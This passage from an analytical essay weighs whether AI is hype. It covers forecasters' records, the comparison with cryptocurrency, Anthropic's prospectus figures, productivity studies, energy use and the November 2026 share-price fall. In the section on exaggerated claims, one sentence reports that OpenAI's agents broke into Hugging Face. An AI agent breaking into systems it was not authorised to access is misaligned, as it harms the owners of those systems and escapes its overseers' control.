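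Brooks also decides what counts as fulfilling his predictions. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models, although he explains in the same scorecard that they are built from deep networks. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between any two points they chose, even within a limited part of a major US city, before 2032. Waymo arguably does that now, but Brooks still lists the prediction as open because the cars need human help. Yet he agreed to count cars with remote helpers when judging another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. That was generous, because it made the prediction easier to disprove, but by the same standard his 2032 prediction has probably already failed.

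### Forecasts by groups

Averaging many people's forecasts removes some individual quirks. In one survey, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. AI Futures Project notes that they also expected the leading AI companies' revenue to be about half what the companies actually earned. They overestimated the test scores and underestimated the sales, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were mostly hype.

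The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in which the panel forecast when AGI would arrive and how METR's time horizons would change in the near term. The institute also repeated a question from its first round, in the summer of 2025, so readers can see whether the panel has changed its mind. The accuracy of the forecasts can be judged only once the outcomes are known, which will be much sooner for METR's measurements than for AGI.

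On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the expected date of "weakly general AI" moved later while benchmark scores were rising. The definition requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a Turing test modelled on an old chatbot competition that no longer runs. The expected date may therefore depend as much on when someone will organise that test as on when a machine could pass it, so the move doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become less impressed.

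Even accurate predictions of benchmark scores don't settle who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But it points out that someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong things could expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to arrive slowly. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, could hold their view even if AI scored 100 per cent on every benchmark.

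### Choosing the examples

Anyone can make either camp look foolish by choosing the right examples. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one person's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. It also includes Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. A sceptic could cite many more predictions like these, and an optimist could answer with LeCun's example of the table and Bar-Hillel's of the pen. Even if 900 of 1,000 predictions by sceptics had come true and only 600 of 1,000 by optimists, an optimist could still quote 100 sceptical mistakes.

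The best-known predictions are a biased sample. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People remember this because he was famous, confident and wrong, while hardly anyone quotes the researchers of the time who said they didn't know. The list of three AI winters has a similar bias, because historians chose booms that ended badly.

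Lists of predictions fixed in advance, such as Brooks's table and *AI 2027*, are better evidence than quotations. But forecasters still choose which predictions to include. Brooks says that in 2018 he nearly gave a date by which Bitcoin would fall to $200. He left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies, and it would have been one of his worst predictions.

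## The comparison with cryptocurrency

Bitcoin is the best-known cryptocurrency, a kind of digital money that people can own and trade without a bank. Many computers keep copies of a blockchain, a shared record of who owns what. In 2021 promoters said that blockchains would transform banking, art and shipping, and cryptocurrency prices rose sharply before crashing the next year. Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, reports that crypto start-ups attracted close to $50 billion in 2021 and 2022 but less than $10 billion in 2023. In November 2022 the exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had misused customers' money. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and some critics soon described AI as the next product from the people who had promoted crypto.

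### What the critics say

Castor and Gerard, who both write about cryptocurrency, made the comparison most bluntly in 2023, calling AI "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters." They argued that promoters were attracting investors with a science-fiction story about thinking machines, and that the investors mainly wanted a way to treat workers badly. But they conceded that the technology "is interesting and does things".

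The Revolving Door Project's *AI Evangelists Won't Stop Highlighting The Danger Of Their Technology* (2024) argues that AI executives are promoting their technology the way crypto executives did. Both warned that their technology could be dangerous, which made it sound powerful, and then offered to help Congress regulate it. Companies also relabel ordinary products as AI, it says, as they earlier did with blockchain. The payments company Square renamed itself Block.

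Some people in the industry partly agreed with the comparison. In 2024 Demis Hassabis told the Financial Times that AI had attracted "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", as crypto had. He complained that the hype obscured the science, so his remarks support the claim that AI is exaggerated but not the claim that it has no substance.

In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a talk from December 2025, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that a large technology company which already dominates its market has to keep finding new stories about growth to tell its shareholders. If investors expect a company that earns $10 billion a year to grow quickly, they might pay 30 times its earnings, which makes it worth $300 billion. If they decide that it has finished growing, they might pay only 15 times, and it loses half its value although it earns as much as before. Google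 already handles about nine in ten web searches, so it can't grow much by finding more people who search. Doctorow sees crypto, the metaverse and AI as a series of these growth stories.

Doctorow's argument explains why a company might promote AI even if AI were useless, but the company would have the same reason to promote something that worked. Amazon's cloud computing business was also a growth story, and it became very profitable. Doctorow also expects AI to leave behind cheap chips and some useful free models, while he expects crypto to leave almost nothing.

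Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They define hype as exaggerating something that people supposedly must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out, which also describes the crypto boom well. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for several different kinds of automation, such as deciding who gets a loan, sorting photographs, recommending films and generating text. The shared name makes each seem cleverer, because a buyer impressed by a chatbot may trust a program that screens job applicants. Bender and Hanna accept some well-tested uses, including spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine most closely.

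Zitron (2026), in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, is mainly angry about the cost. He grants that language models can speed up "small units of work", but he wouldn't trust one with anything important. He describes spending half an hour getting a model to fix an add-on for his son's Minecraft game, which it eventually "sort of" did, and considers that a poor return on more than a trillion dollars of investment. His complaint could be right even if the models are useful, because a useful product can still be worth less than it costs.

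### The same promoters

The two industries share investors, companies and founders. The investment firm Sequoia Capital published a glowing profile of Bankman-Fried, later deleted it, and had turned to AI by 2023. IBM moved its failed blockchain unit into the unit that ran Watson, its disappointing AI system. Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic.

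How much this proves depends on what else the same people have backed. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{useless}\mid\text{backed})}{P(\text{useful}\mid\text{backed})}=\frac{P(\text{useless})}{P(\text{useful})}\times\frac{P(\text{backed}\mid\text{useless})}{P(\text{backed}\mid\text{useful})}$$

If Sequoia backs 30 per cent of the fashionable technologies that turn out useless and 30 per cent of those that turn out useful, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and its support is no evidence of whether a fashionable technology will be useful. Sequoia was also an early investor in Apple and Google, so the actual ratio may be close to 1.

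Someone who lied about crypto may well lie about AI, which is a good reason to ignore what they say about it, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold them for over $1.3 billion to help repay customers. The profit shows only that later investors were willing to pay more, but anyone who had treated Bankman-Fried's support as a sign of a bad investment would have been wrong.

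### Buying in order to sell

Most people who bought cryptocurrency hoped to sell it later at a higher price. In the Federal Reserve's survey of American households for 2021, the height of the boom, 11 per cent of adults had held some as an investment, but only 2 per cent had used it to buy something or make a payment. If Anna pays £100 for a coin that earns no income, she makes a profit only if Ben pays more than £100 for it. Ben then needs a buyer who will pay even more, and whoever owns the coin when the buyers run out bears the loss.

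The industry's revenue depended on this trade. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, took in $7.8 billion in 2021, about 87 per cent of it from fees on trades. Its revenue dropped to $3.2 billion in 2022, when prices fell, and rose to $6.6 billion in 2024, after prices recovered.

Customers buy a language model's answers to use them, not to resell them at a higher price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. A company that pays for Claude to check a contract uses up what it bought, as it does with electricity. The comparison with cryptocurrency therefore fails on this point for the product, though it may still hold for people who buy shares in AI companies.

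Critics also suspect that AI companies and their investors are passing the same money back and forth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies, which also invest in it and sell it computing power. But the three companies were mostly reselling Claude. They billed their own customers for using it, kept a fee and passed on the rest, so the money came from those customers.

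Some of Anthropic's revenue may still depend indirectly on investors. Suppose a start-up charges programmers £20 a month for a coding tool, pays Anthropic £30 a month to run it, and covers the difference with its investors' money. The £30 is real revenue for Anthropic, but it could lose all of it if the investors stop funding the start-up. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few customers this way could hurt. However, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and most of them can pay for it out of their own earnings.

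### Use and revenue

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, most of whom pay nothing. The Federal Reserve found that 12 per cent of American adults had held or used any cryptocurrency in 2021. The two figures cover different populations and periods, but people who ask ChatGPT a question every week use it more actively than people who hold bitcoin in the hope of selling it.

Crypto does have some uses. People in countries with high inflation save and send money in stablecoins, which are tied to the dollar, and these uses would hardly show up in a survey of Americans. Still, a reader who works with computer vision fairly pointed out in a comment under Castor and Gerard's article that AI did useful things in the reader's job, whereas blockchain had come up only when somebody at a meeting asked whether it could make them look more innovative.

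Businesses have been slower to adopt AI than individuals. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months of 2025 and 2026. That is fast growth for a business technology, but nearly four in five firms were still not using AI. The figure also doesn't measure how much each firm used it, so a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that runs its customer service on one.

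Revenue is a better test, because people have to think the product is worth paying for. But much of what the public knows about AI companies' revenue comes from unnamed sources. In September 2026 Axios put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters in October that it was $50 billion and that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The sources may have been counting different things, but $20 billion is a large discrepancy.

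Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on Nasdaq in November. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, but investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so it is better evidence than a leak. The figures up to June come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and the later ones come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year figures minus those for the second quarter.

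| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$974 million |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$567 million |

In a February column, *AI will not save us*, O'Reilly (2026) said that AI earned less than $60 billion a year worldwide. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate of $68 billion.

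Sceptics could also quote the net loss of about $104 billion that the same accounts show for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it is an accounting loss on loans that gave investors the right to take shares instead of repayment. If a $100 loan can now be exchanged for shares worth $300, the company must record the extra $200 as a loss, although it hasn't paid anyone. The loss grew because Anthropic's valuation rose. The operating result in the table excludes this loss, so it is a much better guide to whether revenue from customers covers the company's costs.

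Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, while its operating costs rose by 65 per cent. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice and at high prices. It would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, which may be a sign that competitors are forcing prices down.

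These accounts weaken Zitron's case but don't refute it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing costs were about twice its revenue. A year later they were 55 per cent of revenue, according to the Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But the company has promised to spend some $895 billion, nearly all on computing, so its revenue will have to keep growing for years.

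Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. It would be odd for them to do this if they had found the product useless. Another explanation, from Bender and Hanna's account of hype, is that managers keep spending because they fear falling behind competitors. We can't separate these motives using sales figures alone, so we need to know whether the customers are getting more done.

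### Whether programmers get more done

Programming is the best place to look, since AI companies say their models have changed it most. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

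The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anything from 2 to 39 per cent. The participants also used models from early 2025 and already knew their projects so well that they needed little help. But their mistaken beliefs should worry anyone who relies on surveys, because they show that sincere, skilled users can be wrong about whether a tool helps them.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR didn't trust these estimates, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks AI helped with most, the true improvement was larger. Sceptics who still cite the 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about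 AI in general should mention the follow-up.

Later studies measured output. In July 2026, a study by He and colleagues linked AI to 2.09 times as many pull requests among 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that may rewrite a whole feature or correct one spelling mistake. A developer who splits a job into three requests instead of one triples this measure without doing more work.

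In a study published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases, the finished versions that users receive, by only 30 per cent. They found no corresponding increase in downloads.

The gap between activity and releases doesn't necessarily mean that most of the extra code was worthless. Writing code is only part of the work on a release, which also involves deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing other people's changes. If coding takes a share c of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the time needed for a release falls from 1 to

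$$T=(1-c)+\frac{c}{s}$$

An increase of 180 per cent in coding makes s equal to 2.8. Thirty per cent more releases means that each takes 1/1.3, or about 0.77, times as long as before. Both are true if c is about 0.36. So we should expect this result if programmers spend just over a third of their time on coding and AI doesn't help with the rest.

The download figures are harder to dismiss. People have limited time for new software, and some of the extra releases may have been improvements to programs they already had. But much of the additional software may not have been worth having. The study supports the claim that AI helps people write code, but it offers much less evidence that this benefits everyone else.

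### Profits, and the 95 per cent of pilots that supposedly fail

McKinsey's survey of companies, published in August 2026, contains some of the best evidence for the hype claim. Only 37 per cent of firms reported that AI had had any effect on their earnings. That share was unchanged from a year before, even though the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent.

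The question covered only whether there was an effect, so we can't tell from the answers whether the 37 per cent gained more than they had the year before. AI can also bring real benefits that don't show up in profits. If two translation agencies both use it to cut their costs by 30 per cent and then cut their prices to compete for the same clients, the clients pay less, but neither agency gets the higher profits it may have been promised when it bought AI.

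Sceptics more often quote the figure that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report published in summer 2025 by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior managers at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

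For AI tools designed for a particular task, 60 per cent of organisations had looked into buying or building one, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had succeeded. The famous 95 per cent is everyone else, including the organisations that never tried. Among those that ran a pilot, the success rate was

$$\frac{5}{20}=25\%$$

A failure rate of 75 per cent is much lower, though still high. General chatbots did better, as about 40 per cent of organisations had put one into use. Employees at most of the companies also used their own chatbot accounts for work, whether or not their employers had a successful project.

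The sample was small and not random, and "success" depended on what interviewees chose to mention. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and its report recommended tools that learn and remember, as such agents are meant to do. The report is decent evidence that many companies were struggling with AI in early 2025, but it can't support a figure as exact as 95 per cent, and it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

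### Energy

Cryptocurrency's critics complained for years about Bitcoin's electricity use, and AI's critics now make the same complaint. In April 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that Bitcoin used 138 terawatt-hours a year, about half a per cent of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and expected this to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI. AI could therefore become a bigger burden on power grids than Bitcoin, if it isn't already. Some former Bitcoin miners now rent their sites to AI companies.

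Twice as many AI chips can answer roughly twice as many questions, but adding Bitcoin miners doesn't let the network handle more payments. Miners are computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the blockchain by guessing numbers until one of them finds a number that works. When more miners join, the network automatically makes a working number harder to find, so a new batch still appears about every ten minutes. If everyone switched off half their machines, the network would adjust and soon handle as many payments as before. The extra electricity used by more miners does make the record more expensive to falsify, which Bitcoin's supporters value.

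Bitcoin uses about 840 kilowatt-hours of electricity per transaction, at about 450,000 transactions a day. Google reports that a typical Gemini request uses 0.24 watt-hours, about 3.5 million times less. This exaggerates the contrast, because one more Bitcoin transaction uses hardly any extra energy and Google's figure leaves out training. But it still shows why "AI wastes energy like Bitcoin" is a poor description of everyday chatbot requests, such as asking for a recipe.

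The comparison works better for training. When several companies each train a huge model mainly to stay ahead of one another, some of the electricity goes into competing, as it does with miners. Customers may gain little from a choice of five nearly identical models, apart from lower prices. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is a hopeful precedent. In September 2022 it replaced its guessing competition with another method and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent, though nobody has found a saving that large for AI.

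### Exaggerated claims

The analogy is strongest in what companies say about their use of the technology. During the crypto boom, Pfizer, Shell and the shipping company Maersk announced blockchain projects, which the Revolving Door Project says didn't amount to much. Maersk and IBM built a blockchain called TradeLens to track the world's shipping containers, but announced in 2022 that they would close it because too few other companies had joined. Similarly, in March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they didn't.

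Even so, many claims about AI that were too early or too large later proved partly true, whereas a blockchain that was supposed to transform shipping closed down. Zitron says that when he imagined what the models might do in a year, his answer was "the same thing, I guess". The games and mathematics tests of 2026 show that he was wrong about the models, regardless of his own experience using them at home.

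It has also become harder to defend the claim that warnings of danger are just advertising. A warning can be true even if it benefits the executive who gives it, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. A better test of sincerity is whether a company gives anything up. Crypto executives who warned about their technology generally went on selling it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, Indian Express reports, and a delay costs money when competitors are close behind. The delay doesn't prove that the company's more extreme warnings are right, and it isn't evidence that other companies are sincere if they warn of danger and then carry on as before.

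Bender and Hanna recommend asking what a product automates instead of whether "AI" works. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams because a facial recognition program had wrongly matched his driving licence to a film of a shoplifter. Companies sell both that kind of program and models that write software as "AI". Bender and Hanna are right that a model's success at writing software is no reason to trust a facial recognition program with an arrest, but the wrongful arrest is also no evidence that the model can't write software.

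## The investment bubble and the fall in share prices of November 2026

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI shares are overpriced, that AI companies will never earn back what they spend, or that the technology doesn't work. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a drug that cures migraines, and will eventually earn $15 billion from it. If investors value the company at $60 billion because they expect the drug to cure baldness too, its shares are overpriced, but the drug works and pays for itself. If a competitor then sells the same drug at half the price, the company may never earn back its $10 billion, but the drug still cures migraines. The steep fall in AI shares in November 2026 bears mainly on whether they had been overpriced.

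### How to recognise a bubble

A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a sharp fall. This definition is hard to apply while prices are still rising, because nobody knows the later earnings yet. The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on share prices, doubts that the idea is useful. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline.

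Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018). They looked for every case since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled in two years and beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50 per cent over five years, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 cases, and counted a crash whenever the shares fell by 40 per cent or more within the next two years.

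The shares crashed in 21 of the 40 cases, or 53 per cent. The chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period was only 14 per cent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017). The risk rose with the size of the boom, from 20 per cent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80 per cent for those that had beaten it by 150.

Fama was still partly right, because the average return after a boom was about the same as the market's. If half the industries in a group lose 45 per cent and the other half gain 75 per cent, the average gain is 15 per cent, even though half of them crashed. American health companies' shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose over 65 per cent a year for three more years. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30 per cent on average before they peaked. Someone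 who correctly foresees a crash can therefore lose a lot of money by betting on it too soon.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when their rise had accelerated, when companies were issuing many new shares, and when newer companies' shares had risen more than older ones'. Fast sales growth did not help distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that didn't. So Anthropic's rapid revenue growth is a good answer to the claim that nobody wants its product, but not to the prediction that AI shares will crash.

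The 53 per cent figure is a rough probability, because the test covers only forty cases and some of them overlap. Four were computing and electronics industries in the late 1990s, all part of the dot-com boom.

### What the spending has to earn

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres and other long-lasting assets, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Companies don't count the whole cost of such equipment against their profits at once. They write it off, which means spreading the cost over the years they expect to use it. If the whole $725 billion bought equipment that lasts five years, the write-off would be $145 billion a year. The equipment also costs money to run. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 per cent of revenue, the yearly revenue needed to break even is

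$$R=\frac{725/5}{1-0.4}\approx \$242\ \text{billion}$$

That pays for only one year's purchases. If the four companies kept spending at the same rate, by the fifth year they would be writing off five years' purchases at once and would need about $1.2 trillion a year. Investors also want a return on their money. If they could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, the annual revenue needed for the first year's purchases would rise from $242 billion to about $319 billion.

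For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning between $120 billion and $140 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, and only part of that goes to the owners of data centres. But the four companies also use their computers to sell advertising, run web searches and rent out ordinary computing, so AI labs don't have to pay for everything. The five-year life is a guess too, since buildings last much longer and a chip may be out of date in three years.

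The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports a more alarming comparison from Axios. Technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, but forecasts of the revenue from it go no higher than $3.6 trillion. If both figures are totals up to 2030, comparing them exaggerates the problem. Suppose a company buys $100 million of equipment every year for five years, and each purchase brings in $30 million a year for the five years after it. By the end of the fifth year the company has spent $500 million and taken in only $300 million, although every purchase will eventually bring in $150 million. The gap would still be a serious problem for a company that had borrowed the money and had to repay it before that revenue arrived.

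### Debt and circular deals

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses, but many companies that build data centres do not. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies would issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. Some of the borrowers are "neoclouds", which build data centres and rent them to AI developers. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, began as a cryptocurrency miner.

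In October the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds passed 16 per cent. The yield is the yearly return an investor would get by buying the bond at its current price. Lenders ask for this much when they are worried about being repaid. If one borrower in ten repays nothing at the end of a year, a lender has to charge the others about 11 per cent to break even. Minevich cites a Reuters report that puts the chance of CoreWeave defaulting within five years at nearly 63 per cent.

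Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has helped pay for the boom by investing in companies that then buy its chips. In an interview for Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Jensen Huang is out. An AI expert explains what his exit means*, Marcus compared Nvidia to a bank "backstopping everything". Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, and agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell before the end of 2032.

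To see why such deals worry investors, suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports sales of $10 billion and a profit of $7 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares in the lab. If investors expect the profit to recur every year and value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, the deal adds $140 billion to the chip maker's value. If the lab later goes bankrupt, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer.

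The deal isn't necessarily foolish. Car makers lend people money to buy their cars, which works well as long as the buyers have jobs. Minevich says it would be "irresponsible" to call the whole system a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. Whether the chip maker's investment is sound depends on whether the lab can find customers who spend their own money, as most of Anthropic's large customers appear to. But outsiders may struggle to judge the risk. The Standard (2026) quotes a warning from the European Central Bank that companies' stakes in and promises to one another made AI debt even harder to assess.

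Rising valuations can also increase reported profits directly. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so when investors value Anthropic more highly, both companies report a gain, even if they haven't sold any shares. A blog post by dshr (2026) quotes an estimate that gains outside their ordinary business added $69.2 billion to the profits of Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2026. By the same estimate, this inflated the total profits of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, by about 12 per cent. If that is right, some of the profits that seemed to justify high share prices came from rising valuations.

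### The fall and the partial recovery

The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October 2026. By Friday 20 November it had fallen 11.6 per cent, and Nvidia had fallen about 48 per cent from its own October peak. That Friday was the worst day. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* reports that Nvidia lost 14 per cent that day and an index of chip companies lost 10.7 per cent.

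News reports disagree about the Nasdaq Composite, an index in which technology companies have a large share. Fakti says it fell by 5.3 per cent over the week, but that was the fall on Friday alone. The index closed at 25,136.27 on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), and at 22,617.73 a week later, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). The fall for the week was therefore

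$$\frac{25{,}136.27-22{,}617.73}{25{,}136.27}\approx 10.0\%$$

Anthropic listed its shares on Thursday 19 November, during the fall in share prices. It had sold them at $83 each, and they reached $115.10 that day, which briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion. They fell to $88.91 on Friday and dipped below $83 the following week.

The midterm elections worried investors because voters had backed candidates who wanted fewer new data centres and tougher rules for AI. Traders also expected interest rates to rise, and many investors doubted that the spending on AI would pay off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and investors feared that his successor would stop supporting indebted companies such as CoreWeave. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Nvidia's shares rose by as much as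 34 per cent that day, and CoreWeave's by 24 per cent.

Nvidia's value jumped by a third because one man returned to his job, though its chips were no faster on Monday than on Friday, so its value is a poor measure of what AI can do. But his return did matter to companies that relied on his willingness to finance them, so the jump supports critics who say the boom depends heavily on Nvidia's money.

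By early December, prices had recovered much of what they had lost:

| | 20 November | 1–2 December |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, compared with 6 October | −11.6% | about −5% |
| S&P 500, since the start of the year | +0.9% | +8.1% |
| Nasdaq, since the start of the year | −2.7% | +6.2% |
| Nvidia, compared with its October peak | −48% | −34% |
| Anthropic's share price | $88.91 | $110.76 |

The December figures come from The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) and La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026), except for the comparison of the S&P 500 with its October high, which is calculated from the other figures. Nvidia was still far below its old price. A share that loses 34 per cent has to rise by more than half to recover its value.

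The Business Times also reports that investors were paying about 17 times expected earnings for the S&P 500, the lowest ratio since 2023. That looks cheap for a bubble, but it assumes that companies will earn as much as expected. If paper gains inflated those expected earnings by 12 per cent, the ratio without those gains would be about 19.

### Whether the bubble has burst

On 16 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that it "sure looks like the bubble has finally popped". One of his reasons was that Nvidia would probably stop financing the industry without Huang. Huang came back a week later, which made that reason much weaker.

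His other reason is that no AI company has a technical "moat", an advantage its competitors can't copy. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus says he predicted in 2023 that everyone would train similar models on similar data, then have to cut prices to compete. This could happen even if the technology works. Airlines have often struggled to make money even though aeroplanes are extremely reliable, because passengers can choose another airline.

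Marcus also connects the finances to the technology, arguing in *The AI bubble is all over now baby* that language models can't be reliable without proper models of the world, and that without reliability profits will be limited. But an unreliable product can be profitable if its mistakes are easy to catch. A programmer will pay for code that takes ten minutes to check and would have taken two hours to write, even if some of it is wrong. Marcus's argument is much stronger for work that takes as long to check as to do. He doesn't expect language models to disappear, even if the companies that make them do badly.

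His record on timing is mixed. In September 2025 he called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble", and Oracle's shares have since fallen by about 61 per cent. But Nvidia's shares kept reaching new records for another year. Even on 20 November 2026 they cost roughly three times as much as in August 2023, when he first warned that generative AI might be a financial dud. The work of Greenwood and colleagues would lead us to expect this, since it is much easier to say that prices may crash than when they will.

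The economist Dean Baker also thinks the bubble is bursting, and he is glad. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) argues that a bubble sends money to the wrong places, much as a stubborn central planner might keep funding obsolete factories. The longer it lasts, the more people it hurts when it ends, including those whose pension funds own AI shares. He said prices might partly recover, and they began to do so the same day. He had expected the largest technology companies to escape serious harm, because they could cancel data centres and keep the money. But Google's shares fell 10.3 per cent in the week to 20 November, and he admits this undermines his theory.

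James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks it plausible that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but he can't tell whether a larger bubble in AI as a whole is deflating too. Shares in Micron, a memory-chip maker, nearly quadrupled in three months, then lost more than half their value. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled after it listed in 2025, then fell back to about where they began. Shares in chip companies in general doubled, then fell by 43 per cent.

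That last fall just meets Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash. But they used monthly figures, which would show a smaller fall if prices partly recovered before the end of the month. Mackintosh's reading fits the prices best, because the companies whose shares fell furthest were mostly those that had borrowed heavily or depended on other companies' building plans.

The economist Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden, thinks there is "some degree of bubble" and that it is deflating. He expects the trouble to spread beyond chips and neoclouds, but acknowledges the limits of what anyone can know. He counts 45 falls of at least 10 per cent in American share prices since 1929, including this one. Only 15 of the earlier 44 coincided with a recession. Gary Gensler, who used to run the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is more definite. Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the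 AI bubble is likely to burst* reports his prediction that AI shares will fall and the economy will weaken before November 2028.

The recovery in December doesn't refute any of them. Bernstein points out that prices also rallied several times after the first fall in 2000. After 125 trading days the market had nearly regained its peak, and then it fell for more than two years. In 1987 the first weeks looked much worse than those of 2026, but prices recovered fairly quickly.

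### What railways and the dot-com crash show

Bernstein holds that AI may transform the economy and still be a bubble, because railways, electricity and the internet all led to bubbles. The British investors who lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s were right that trains would change the country. But companies built competing lines between the same towns, construction cost more than they had promised, and railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The length of railway in Britain more than doubled in the same period.

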